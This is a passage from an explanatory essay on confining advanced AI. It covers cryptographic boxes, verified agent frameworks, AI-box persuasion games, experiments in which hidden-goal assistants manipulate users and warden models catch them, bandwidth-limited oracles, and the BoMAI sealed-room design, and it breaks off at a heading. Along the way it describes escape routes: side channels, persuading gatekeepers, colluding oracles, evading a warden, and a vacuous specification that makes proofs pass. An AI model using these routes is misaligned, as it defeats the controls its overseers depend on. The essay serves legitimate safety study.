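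This approach depends on a reliable automatic test of friendliness, which nobody has. Christiano acknowledged that certifying an AI as friendly was probably very difficult and suggested a more modest use. Operators could ask the AI to solve a problem with one correct answer, check the answer under encryption, and decrypt it only if it was right. If the problem had several correct answers, the AI could still influence people by choosing among them.

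The key is another weak point, because a computer that uses it may leak traces of it. Whoever controls the keys and the safety test also decides whether and when a superintelligence gets out, as Jaworski notes in the LessWrong post *FHE can't save us*.

### What the encryption costs

Homomorphic encryption hides data by adding a little random noise to it. Each calculation makes the noise grow, and too much noise makes the result impossible to decrypt. MIT EECS's *Security scheme could protect sensitive data during cloud computation* explains that users can either limit the number of operations, especially multiplications, or add noise-reducing steps that take a massive amount of extra computation. A large AI model needs an enormous number of multiplications.

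In an earlier version of the post, *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, Jaworski estimated in 2024 that an encrypted AI would need between 100 and 1,000,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one. In one comparison, an encrypted image classifier took 1.8 seconds to process a picture of a handwritten digit, 1,978 times as long as the 0.91 milliseconds Jaworski's laptop took without encryption. The two measurements came from different machines, and recognising a digit takes far less work than running a language model.

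The rewritten post raises the bottom of the range to 1,000 and suggests that breakthroughs in both algorithms and chips might eventually reduce the overhead to between 10 and 100 times. These figures are guesses, and they don't fit well with the post's other evidence. The post reports that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds instead of nanoseconds, a factor of billions. It also gives a formula in which the overhead doubles with each sequential step, so twenty steps would exceed a factor of a million. The noise-reducing steps exist to prevent that kind of growth.

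Much of Jaworski's pessimism concerns encrypting an AI's entire training. Encrypting only a test of a finished model would add overhead to far less computation, although the model would have been trained outside the cryptographic box. Christiano has since become sceptical of the approach himself. He thinks even a tenfold overhead would be hard to accept, and he expects widely deployed AI systems to cause serious trouble before a tightly confined one does so through side channels.

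The guarantee also rests on assumptions that nobody has proved. Homomorphic encryption is secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, such as recovering a secret from many equations that each contain a small error. Proving that they are hard would also settle P versus NP, a major open question in mathematics. Individual schemes can also be flawed. The security researcher Olejnik describes flaws in several published schemes from the same branch of cryptography, including one in which an attacker could usually compute the secret key from the public one. These flaws don't make the underlying problems any easier to solve, but a cryptographic box would have to use a particular scheme, which could have flaws of its own.

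AI systems have begun to find new attacks on encryption. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* discusses a 2026 attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher, and judges it a modest improvement on work from 2013 and nowhere near practical. AES relies on different mathematics from homomorphic encryption, so this result doesn't threaten Christiano's scheme. But anyone relying on a cryptographic box has to consider that the AI inside may be good at breaking encryption.

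### Splitting the AI among three computers

*A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a reply to Christiano, proposes a method that needs no unproved mathematical assumption. It uses secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s, to divide the AI among three computers so that no single computer holds any information about it.

Suppose the secret is the number 5. The operator draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5 and has a random slope, say 3. The first computer receives the line's height one step along, which is 8, the second receives 11 and the third receives 14. Any single height is compatible with every possible secret, but two heights are enough to work out the line and find the 5. (Real systems use a finite set of numbers, so that one share reveals nothing at all.)

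To add two secrets, each computer adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder because multiplying two lines gives a curve, and the computers must exchange messages to turn the curve back into a line. With addition and multiplication, they can carry out any computation. Because no computer holds any information about the AI, the AI can't make any one of them behave in a revealing way, even if it has unlimited computing power.

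The post tests the method on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. Each step took about one second, three times as long as without the protection. This is a much better result than Jaworski's, but the three "computers" were lists inside one program. In a real box they would have to be far apart, because two machines that leaked their shares to each other would defeat the scheme. The post recommends at least a kilometre, since researchers have shown that covert channels can work over 87.5 metres. Each exchange would then take longer, and although the computers could send many messages at once, a large model would still need a long series of exchanges. The test is therefore not good evidence that a language model would run at a third of its normal speed.

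Jaworski estimates that multi-party computation would increase the overhead at least 100-fold, but that estimate is for a different design. It adds multi-party computation to homomorphic encryption so that several institutions must agree before anyone can decrypt the AI. In both designs, the operator still has to decide what to do with a decrypted answer.

### Verifying the barrier

Developers can formally verify the barrier instead of the AI, which helps because a barrier can be small, ordinary software. Moon and Varshney (2026) did this in *Containment Verification* for an agentic framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions such as opening a file.

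Moon and Varshney's proof treats the AI as a procedure that might return any action, and assumes nothing about its goals, training or intelligence. The framework accepts only a fixed list of action types, and they have to prove that it enforces the rules for every possible value of each type. They write the rules as a condition Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state of the system before a step, a is the action the AI requests, e is the resulting event at the boundary with the outside world, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the framework rejects an action, e is an event with no effect.

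The proof has two parts. The first shows that a simplified model of the framework satisfies the condition for any sequence of actions. The second shows that the detailed design starts in a state that matches the simplified model, and that each of its steps matches a step the model permits, so the detailed design also satisfies the condition at every step.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, using an interface with four types of action. The verified version lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. They believe it is the first agentic framework verified this way. Unlike the impossible function Harm, the framework never has to determine whether an action would hurt someone.

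The guarantee holds only if every effect the AI can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface. It also depends on which actions the interface allows. If one of them is "run any command", the framework won't restrict which commands the AI runs. Moon and Varshney therefore want developers to run the framework on top of the usual sandboxes. Those have flaws too, and the paper cites a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

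They describe the guarantee as independent of the AI's capability. That is true of attacks through the interface, where a cleverer AI has no more options than a stupid one. But a cleverer AI would be better at finding a route that the proof doesn't cover, so although the theorem stays true, its assumptions become less likely to hold.

### Asking the AI for a proof

A verified barrier can also inspect what the AI produces. In proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, a program arrives with a proof that it obeys the rules of the computer that will run it. The computer checks the proof and doesn't run the program if the check fails. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is usually quick, taking one to three milliseconds in early experiments with network filters. The technique is appealing for programs written by an AI because the check works even if the author is untrustworthy.

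Quinn Dougherty built a prototype that applies this idea to containment and wrote it up in November 2025. The announcement of an earlier talk, *AI Safety Thursdays—Formal Containment*, describes the aim as "a narrow form of enforceable safety". The user states what will be true before a program runs (the precondition) and what must be true when it finishes (the postcondition). For example, the precondition might be that x is a positive number, and the postcondition that y is twice x. The boxed AI writes a program and a proof that, if the precondition holds, the postcondition will hold when the program finishes. The program leaves the box only if Lean, a proof checker, confirms that the proof is valid.

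The prototype uses a tiny teaching language whose programs do little more than change the values of variables. These programs have almost no means of leaking anything, so Dougherty can satisfy Lampson's rules for confinement with little extra work. The same simplicity makes the result hard to extend to programs that use files, networks and other software. *Proofs, Not Prayers* proposes a more useful version, in which an AI would build a calculator app for a phone and prove that it has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour. The post acknowledges that this approach is also flawed, though less so than the alternatives, or at least in different ways.

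Supporters of "provably safe" or "guaranteed safe" AI want proofs about what an AI will do to the world, based on a formal model of the world and a formal definition of safety. Verifying a box is easier because it requires only a model of the box's boundary. For example, someone who wanted to prove that a DNA synthesis machine would never make a dangerous pathogen would first have to define mathematically which sequences are dangerous. Verifying a box that had no connection to the machine would not require that definition.

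### What lies outside the proof

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* explains that a proof can guarantee that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. For example, a rule that an agent may read only files in its workspace is easy to state and verify, but it does not protect a password that someone carelessly saved there. Similarly, an agent with permission to use an email tool can send a harmful email without breaking any rule. In both cases the software does what the proof guarantees, and the mistake is in what people specified. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some of his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

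Most proofs also leave out the hardware. Moon and Varshney exclude timing, side channels, hardware faults and interactions between concurrent processes. They note that the proof of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, excludes hardware faults too. A program proved never to send a message over the network could therefore still signal through its power use. Moon and Varshney's guarantee also depends on the proof checker, the compiler that turns the verified design into a working program, and a small piece of unverified code that converts the model's output into actions.

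The human reader is the hardest part of a box to cover in a proof. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation, because judging them means interpreting what the AI has written. Even if a verified barrier ensures that an answer reaches only the operator's screen, following that answer may be unwise.

### Can AI make the proofs cheaper?

Formal verification has traditionally needed so much skilled labour that people have used it only for small, critical programs. Dougherty measured the "verification burden", the effort an AI spends proving a program relative to the effort of writing it, and found ratios between 1.5 and 4.2 in the toy language. According to an attendee's notes from the June 2025 talk (*Toronto AI Safety Meetup*, 2025), the method didn't work well on the frontier models of the time, though there was hope for later ones.

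By 2026, AI could do considerably more of the work. Moon and Varshney used two Claude models to write the specification, the model of the framework and the proofs, and to repair proofs that failed. They ran the process four times on two small agents, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). Every final proof passed the checker, which took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each part. They don't compare these figures with the cost of human labour, and they haven't yet tried the process on a large commercial framework, let alone a hypervisor or a chip.

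The same experiment shows why making proofs easier to produce may not make a secure box equally easy to build. An AI that can see a program might write a specification that just describes what the program does, so Moon and Varshney normally hid the code while the AI wrote the safety rules. They also added tests to catch specifications that were empty or too weak. For comparison, they let the AI see the code in two runs, one of which involved an agent whose important actions didn't fit the template for the rules. The AI left the relevant record blank, so a rule that applied to everything in the record was true only because the record was empty. The specification passed all the tests and the proof was valid, but nothing checked the actions that mattered. Moon and Varshney propose a further test to confirm that each safety rule applies to something that can actually happen.

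## Could the AI persuade someone to let it out?

A proof about software offers no protection if the person who can release the AI decides to do so. Many people say they would simply refuse, and in 2002 Yudkowsky invented a role-playing game, now known as the AI-box experiment, to challenge that claim.

### How the game works

One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper. They type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out. The gatekeeper has a financial reason to refuse. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games and promised to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first and $20 in the second if he failed. The players agreed in advance only on secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules afterwards.

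Some of those rules help the gatekeeper, who must continue the conversation but may use bad logic, refuse to be convinced or drop out of character. The AI player can't bribe or threaten the gatekeeper outside the game. A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily chooses it, so the AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper merely accepts a complex blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

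Other rules help the AI. The AI player decides how any test in the imaginary world turns out, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one and say that it works. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week and the conversation resumes at once. The gatekeeper can't consult friends or refer the decision to a committee. The gatekeeper also has the ability and the right to release the AI.

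The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more. Yudkowsky wanted to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and concluding that they would have resisted, since the AI player might have used a different approach on them.

### The record

Both gatekeepers released the AI in 2002. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. One offer was $5,000 if he could get out. He checked that the players could afford to lose. He won the first of the three, lost the next two, and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

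Justin Corwin ran the largest series, 26 games with no time limit. He approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached Yudkowsky. According to *AI boxing* on the LessWrong wiki, both men got out in many of their games but not all. The wiki gives no count of Corwin's wins and losses.

Other players have had mixed results. Ron Garret (2008), in *Reflections on being an AI in a box*, reports that he failed to get out, but the attempt convinced him that a superhuman AI would have no trouble. A LessWrong user called Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage won once in each role later that year. Tuxedage won as gatekeeper when the other player, Fjoelsvider, agreed to stay in the box, so persuasion can work in both directions.

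After that, Tuxedage played two more games as the AI and lost both. The gatekeepers paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 if they had released the AI. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage reports having estimated a 90% chance of winning the first game and 85% for the second, while the gatekeepers had put it at 2% and less than 1%. Both gatekeepers said afterwards that they had come close to giving in, and they thought Tuxedage would have an 80% or 90% chance against an average person. Tuxedage was less sure, and wondered whether the earlier win had been luck and whether the gatekeepers were justifying the money they had spent.

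pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, reports another win for the AI, as does *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

| AI player | Games | AI released | Conditions |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | Stakes of $10 and $20 |
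| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | 1 | Stakes of thousands of dollars |
| Corwin | 26 | Many, not all | No time limit |
| Garret, 2008 | 1 | 0 | Two hours |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 4 | 1 | Rules and stakes varied |
| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | 1 | 0 | AI player conceded |
| pinkgothic, 2015 | 1 | 1 | Player's own report |
| Player in *I played as AI in AI box* | 1 | 0 | Anonymous gatekeeper |
| Opponent in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* | 1 | 1 | Two-hour limit |

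Outside Corwin's series, the AI was released in six of the fourteen games in the table. This 43% shouldn't be read as an escape rate, because the table includes only games that somebody chose to write up, and a gatekeeper who gives in has more to write about than one who is bored for two hours. Tuxedage believed that people had played a great many games and that the AI had won hardly any of them, and called such wins a statistical anomaly.

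### What the games can establish

Critics object that the game tests only whether one person can outwit another under arbitrary rules. A real operator could end the conversation, ask a colleague or wait a day before deciding. Defenders reply that Yudkowsky was answering a much narrower claim, that no words could persuade a determined person to release an AI. One sincere release is enough to refute that claim. The AI player got one in a few hours with only human intelligence, and a superintelligence would presumably do at least as well.

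I think the reply succeeds, but it doesn't make the game a good model of a working box. It shows that a person's confidence that they would refuse is poor evidence that they will. One gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage similarly said that failing to imagine a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate the chance of being persuaded.

Even this limited result relies on trusting the players. No outsider has seen the logs of Yudkowsky's games, so readers can't check whether he persuaded the gatekeepers within the rules. His losses are some evidence of honesty, since someone who had arranged the early wins would have had little reason to risk failing in public later. Tuxedage's win is better documented, because a third party read the log and confirmed that the players followed the rules. The computer scientist Hal Finney also suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before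 the game. Readers could then see how committed the gatekeeper had been, even if the game stayed secret.

We can't estimate from these games how often a gatekeeper would fail. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to use a box for superhuman AI and couldn't imagine being persuaded, though he relaxed it for the three later games. Tuxedage chose the highest bidders. The rules also changed. Tuxedage barred gatekeepers from doing other things during the game and from answering everything with a single letter, but he let one gatekeeper decide the facts of the imaginary world, which is normally the AI player's job. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

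Yudkowsky won both of the games he played for small sums and lost two of the three he played for large ones. These results are weak evidence that people become much harder to persuade when they have something real to lose. That would be encouraging if true, because the stakes of releasing a dangerous AI would be enormous. But a large bet gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even after deciding that release would be best for the imaginary world, while a real gatekeeper who believed that release was best for the real world would have no such reason. Five games are also too few to separate the effect of money from other differences between the players.

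### How well current models persuade

Researchers can now put an actual AI in the persuader's role. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 120 people recruited online. Each participant made decisions in four scenarios while chatting with an AI assistant. In two of them, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal that conflicted with the participant's interests, and in the other two it was only there to help.

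The scenarios involved hiring one of two candidates, choosing a business strategy, investing in one of three funds, and setting up a coding assistant. A hostile assistant might push the weaker candidate or a fund with a high broker's fee. The chats lasted nine to eleven turns. Without any protection, participants made the choice the hostile assistant pushed 65.4% of the time. That figure includes people who would have made the same choice anyway, so it overstates how often the AI changed someone's mind.

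The coding scenario comes closest to boxing. The hostile assistant, already running on the user's behalf, tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory, which holds most of a person's files. This was more access than its task required. An AI in a sandbox could request extra access in the same way, and an operator might grant it without thinking of it as a release.

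Wachowiak and colleagues also gave some of the hostile assistants the participant's personality scores and answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. This made no significant difference in any scenario. The estimates ranged from 18.8 percentage points worse to 20.1 points better, so the study was too small to rule out an important effect. It provides little evidence on whether hiding gatekeepers' identities from the AI would help a laboratory much.

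Ordinary security already has to deal with persuasive people, so they are a useful comparison. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that leading models could outperform human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. But people complied less over repeated interactions once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. If an AI is confined for months and its gatekeeper catches it trying to mislead them, later attempts may be harder.

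People seem to have little protection against an AI that argues for false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told several leading models that they could lie and had them argue for or against conspiracy theories. The models substantially raised belief when they argued for the theories and lowered it when they argued against them. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. However, arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections could undo the harm from arguments for them.

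### Changing a mind and breaking a rule

Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts. Arguments against a conspiracy theory greatly improved the posts, but arguments for one had little effect on them, even though those arguments had changed what people believed. A change in belief therefore doesn't always change behavior, and releasing an AI is a much more serious act than writing a post.

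An opinion can also change gradually and without risk to the person who holds it, whereas a gatekeeper has to take a definite step, usually against instructions and at the risk of losing a job or worse. The participants in Wachowiak's experiment were choosing among permitted options with help from an assistant they had no particular reason to distrust. A trained operator would know that the AI might be trying to get out. For these reasons, 65.4% is probably far too high an estimate of how often the same model would persuade such an operator to release it in a single chat.

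Other differences favour the AI. Wachowiak and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash as the hostile assistant partly because it responded quickly, and it had only a few minutes of conversation. A boxed AI could have months and many staff to talk to. It might also need much less than a release, such as one extra permission or one person willing to run a program it had written.

The game and the experiments both miss an important part of how persuasion would work when a box is used for testing. A gatekeeper with orders never to release the AI can refuse everything, but a laboratory testing whether a model is safe must be willing to release it if the evidence is good enough. The AI then has to persuade people that the conditions for release are met, which is closer to changing their opinion than to getting them to break a rule.

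### Taking the key away from the gatekeeper

If one gatekeeper can release the AI and has a 1% chance of giving in, the box has at least a 1% chance of failing, no matter how good the hardware is. This minimum exists only because the design lets one person undo every other barrier. Designers can change that, so some people are wrong to conclude that no amount of engineering can reduce the minimum risk from persuasion.

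Prisons face the same problem. Many prisoners argue for their release, but very few get out by persuading a guard. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a game company's forum, Byzantine Laser attributes this partly to layers of guards. A sympathetic guard on the cell block still has to get the prisoner past somebody at the front door who has no relationship with them. Byzantine Laser suggests giving control of the AI's computers, and especially its links to the outside world, to people who have little or no contact with the AI. Another contributor points out that psychologists regularly talk to prisoners without holding the keys to their cells.

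A separate keyholder still has to learn about the AI from somebody, most likely the person who talks to it. If the AI persuades that person, it gains an advocate whom the keyholder knows and trusts. A contributor to the same discussion also notes that people with no key can free an AI indirectly, by building what it designs or running its code on a connected computer. Sending the AI's answers to someone other than the questioner could limit this, but research would be slower and clumsier because the questioner couldn't follow up on an answer without going through another person.

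Yudkowsky's rules exclude this kind of arrangement, but he has suggested future games in which the gatekeeper can physically free the AI but isn't authorized to. None of the games in the table tested this.

### Requiring several people to agree

Yudkowsky also suggested games in which the AI has to persuade all or most of a committee. In one version, the AI can talk to each member secretly, and the members can report those conversations truthfully or falsely. None of the recorded games used a committee either. He expected such games to take much longer, which may be part of the reason.

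In principle, requiring several gatekeepers to agree could make release much less likely. If each of three gatekeepers has a 10% chance of giving in, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three give in is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But their decisions wouldn't be independent if the same argument appealed to all of them, or if the first person convinced went on to convince the others. In the worst case, the chance would stay at 10%. Guillotine's rule that five of seven administrators must approve a looser level of isolation has the same weakness.

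A laboratory could make the gatekeepers' decisions more independent by choosing people with different backgrounds and having one of them read only the transcripts, without the AI or the other gatekeepers knowing about this reader. The AI then couldn't tailor its answers to the reader, although the reader would still see everything it wrote. This arrangement would require more staff, slow decisions and expose more people to the AI's arguments. The AI might also need to persuade only one gatekeeper if it were trying to get information or a favour instead of its freedom.

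### Delays and rotation

A compulsory delay would let gatekeepers reconsider when the AI was no longer talking to them. A reader of *I played as AI in AI box* said that in real life he would answer many of an AI's arguments by thinking about them overnight and asking other smart people, which the game doesn't allow. The best evidence that a delay might help comes from SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage. SoundLogic was unsure about the decision at first but no longer endorsed it after thinking it over. SoundLogic had wanted to release the AI for quite a while during the game, so a pause of a few minutes might not have been enough.

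The benefit comes from time away from the AI, and more time with it could make matters worse. One of Tuxedage's opponents had to leave as soon as the minimum time was up, and Tuxedage believed a longer conversation might have changed the result. A laboratory could therefore combine short sessions with long waits before any irreversible decision. The waits would cause little disruption in a month-long safety test, but they would be hard to accept if people were relying on the AI's advice in an emergency.

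Rotating gatekeepers would give the AI less time to build a relationship with any one of them, but it would also replace people who had learned from experience that the AI was unreliable with people who hadn't. If users comply less as they discover an AI's mistakes, frequent rotation could lose some of that protection unless each new gatekeeper studied the earlier conversations. Rotation hasn't been tested in this setting, and it isn't clear that it would help overall.

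The same need for good records is also an argument against the game's secrecy rule. Tuxedage had described his general approach in earlier posts, and the anonymous gatekeeper in the last game said there was a large chance that he would have given in without those descriptions. Tuxedage also blamed the posts for his loss. This is only one game, but a laboratory training real gatekeepers would want the transcripts that AI-box players have mostly kept private.

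### Limiting what the AI can write

Operators can also give the AI less room for persuasion by making it answer in a fixed technical format or choose from a list of answers they have written. A choice between A and B contains no story or appeal, and the operators can decide in advance what they will do with each answer.

Limiting the AI to choosing from a list of answers written by its operators removes most of the conversation on which the AI-box game depends, along with much of what makes a capable AI useful. An operator who asks why an experiment failed may not know enough to include the right explanation in the list. The AI could also influence events by choosing a false answer, and how much it could achieve depends partly on how many bits of information the operators let it send. None of the games or persuasion experiments tested this restriction, so the case for it rests on the reasoning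 that an AI can't make an argument it has no way to express.

### Automated readers

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a less restrictive safeguard they call a warden, a second AI model that reads the conversation and privately warns the user when it detects possible manipulation. The warden can't block the first AI or read its private reasoning, and the user can ignore the warning.

With a warden, the hostile assistant's success rate fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. The reduction was 39 percentage points in the file-access scenario, 45 in the investment scenario, 38 in the business scenario and 19 in the hiring scenario, where it was not statistically significant. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the assistant it watched. That is encouraging for boxing, since the people confining a very capable AI may not have an equally capable model they trust.

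Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which an AI model played the user. Wardens reduced the hostile models' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even wardens much weaker than the hostile models lowered it by an average of 21.2 percentage points. These simulations covered more scenarios and models than the human experiment, but a model may not respond to persuasion as a person would.

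The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring scenario, it too often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. The false alarms were less harmful in the file-access scenario, where participants usually offered the honest assistant specific files instead of the whole folder it requested. That kind of caution might be useful to an operator guarding a dangerous AI.

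The warden has by far the best evidence of all these safeguards, but the hostile assistant still succeeded 30.4% of the time, so it was not well contained. Participants rated their trust in the warden at an average of 3.9 out of 5, which could be a problem if they took its silence as proof that a conversation was safe. The hostile assistant never saw the warden's messages. A boxed AI that learned how its own warden behaved could look for arguments that the warden didn't recognise as manipulation, and the experiment doesn't show how well a weak warden would work against such an AI.

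## How much information can pass in and out before a box stops working?

Restricting an AI to a list of prepared answers makes it safer but less useful. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines an extreme case in which a superintelligent and possibly hostile program runs in a sealed box at the bottom of the ocean. After a fixed time, the operators cut the power, haul up the box, burn it unopened and launch the ashes into the sun. Byrnes accepts that this would be safe. But nobody would pay for it, because nobody would learn what the program had worked out.

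In 2010, David Chalmers considered building AI systems inside a simulated world from which nothing could escape, and called a truly leakproof version "impossible, or at least pointless". People must at least be able to observe the system for it to be useful, and once they do, information has left the simulation and can affect what they do next. Chalmers also wanted to limit what goes in, because a system that had read human texts could work out how to influence its observers.

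Chalmers concluded that people almost certainly couldn't confine a superintelligence that wanted to leave. He still favoured simulated worlds for earlier, less capable systems, and expected that people could watch them for a time without giving them control over our world. If the systems turned out well, people could open the box in stages, starting with limited communication. Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, replied with a confinement protocol with the similarly modest aim of delaying possible harm while people benefit from the AI. Unlike Chalmers, he would never release the AI, even with good reason to think it benign. Chalmers answered that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

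### Counting the bits that come out

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Each further answer doubles the number of possible messages, so twenty answers can form 2^20, or 1,048,576, different messages. English is predictable enough that a common rough estimate gives it only one bit per character, but a page of prose has about 3,000 characters, so it still carries about 3,000 bits. The number of possible pages has more than 900 digits.

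In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply this kind of limit to an oracle. They pessimistically assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would get its highest reward by escaping, and that at least one possible output would eventually get it out. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" may choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe can't lead to escape. If the designers can't write such a list, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and accept only shorter ones.

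For example, the operators might list some companies and ask whose shares will do best over the next week. They read the answer, wait a week and then reward the oracle. If there are n companies and the chosen one ranks r-th, the reward is (n − r)/(n − 1). With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for picking the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. It must aim only to maximise the reward for this one answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its escape.

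Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that investors who hear the prediction in this example may buy the shares and make it come true, so the oracle has a reason to name whichever company it can most easily push to the top. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anybody hears it. They also suggest a way to reward answers that are hard to judge on their own. If the oracle recommends a research project, the operators can fund that project and another chosen at random, then base the reward on how much better the recommended one turns out.

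*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a 2022 post from a training programme for alignment researchers, proposes a way to decide how much information to ask for. Researchers learn something through every channel between them and the AI, but the AI may also use it to manipulate them. The post recommends opening a channel only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and starting with the tests that teach researchers the most per bit.

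An automated test that reports a whole-number percentage releases less than seven bits. People who read ten pages of transcript to reach the same verdict take in roughly 30,000 bits, and the AI could have chosen any of them for their effect on the reader. The post therefore starts with automated scores, then moves to experiments that look for specific signs of bad goals, and then to tools that examine a model's internal workings (interpretability tools), using coarse ones before fine ones. If a model fails at any stage, the researchers retrain or shelve it.

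The post therefore suggests that once a model is capable enough, a laboratory may do better to remove an interpretability tool or a researcher than to add one, because each new reader is someone else the AI could manipulate. Most safety researchers would find this advice odd. The post's example of such manipulation is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's LaMDA chatbot. Lemoine came to see it as a "sweet kid", shared confidential information about it, invited a lawyer to represent it and eventually lost his job. The post regards this as manipulation that the chatbot did not plan. We can't estimate from one case how often this would happen, but it shows that a professional tester can be vulnerable.

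The post also proposes measuring this trade-off with a contest adapted from Yudkowsky's AI-box game. The human player would earn points for each scientific question the AI player answers correctly and take a large penalty if the AI escapes. Average scores over many games would show which boxes let people learn the most for a given risk, at least against human persuaders.

### Why bits are a poor measure of danger

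The post concedes that raw bits may not be the best measure. Waiting before acting on an answer can make it less risky without changing the number of bits. An AI might also be able to disguise its intentions in one channel but not in another.

The danger of a message depends on what people will do when they receive it. If the operators have agreed to release the AI when a test returns "safe", one bit is enough to release it. A record of the AI's moves in a chess game may carry a couple of hundred bits, but it is hard to see what anyone would use it for other than chess.

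Risk also need not grow smoothly with the number of bits that come out, although the phrase "risk per bit" suggests that it does. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit messages would cause a disaster. A random message would have about a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, but an AI that wanted the disaster and knew which message would cause it would send that one. If the operators had stopped at 19 bits, that message might not have been available, so one extra bit could take the risk from zero to near certainty.

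Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a related problem. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. They trust all 32 versions of each half, but they haven't examined the 1,024 combinations. Splitting the question this way is fine if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, since both would gain from being released.

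Counting bits is still useful because it shows how many possible messages someone would have to check. A person can go through all 32 five-bit messages and decide in advance how to respond to each, and a program might be able to check a million. Nobody can check every possible page of prose, so anyone who wants to read pages from a boxed AI needs some reason to think it wouldn't choose a harmful one.

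### An AI with nothing to gain outside the room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to supply that reason. Their design uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn it numerical rewards. Like the imagined Mario player, a sufficiently capable system of this kind might seize control of its rewards, and it would then benefit from disabling anyone who might interfere. Their system, BoMAI (short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), should have no use for that kind of power. It works as follows:

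1. A human operator shuts the door of a sealed room that contains the AI's screen. An episode begins, with a fixed number of steps, m.
2. At each step the AI prints some text. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The AI chooses its text to get the highest total reward in the current episode. It gives no weight to later episodes, which is why the design is "myopic".
4. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the computer fills in the remaining steps with rewards of 0. Only then does the door open.
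5. The operator can now affect the outside world, but nothing that happens there can change the rewards from the episode that has just ended.

At step j of episode i, the AI maximises the expected value of r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1), where each r is the reward for one step. The sum includes nothing that happens after the episode. Even if the AI knew exactly how to take over a government, the takeover would come too late to earn it any reward, so it would have no reason to write text that started one. The protection comes from delaying the text's effects rather than limiting its length, so the operator can read as many pages as time allows.

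The delay works only if the room is sealed. Cohen and colleagues propose an elaborate design in which the operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and another concrete box with a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If sensors detect a rise in pressure in either near-vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues put the risk to the operator well below a coal miner's. They think vibrations through the solid supports would be the hardest leak to stop, and they would dampen the vibrations and mask what remained with noise. They also consider whether an operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, but a human body blocks only about one every few years. They believe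 a nation or a large company could afford the room.

BoMAI is also designed to perform well. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and the AI learns from the results. It calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, so the calls become rare as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that the AI will eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better.

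### What the theorem needs

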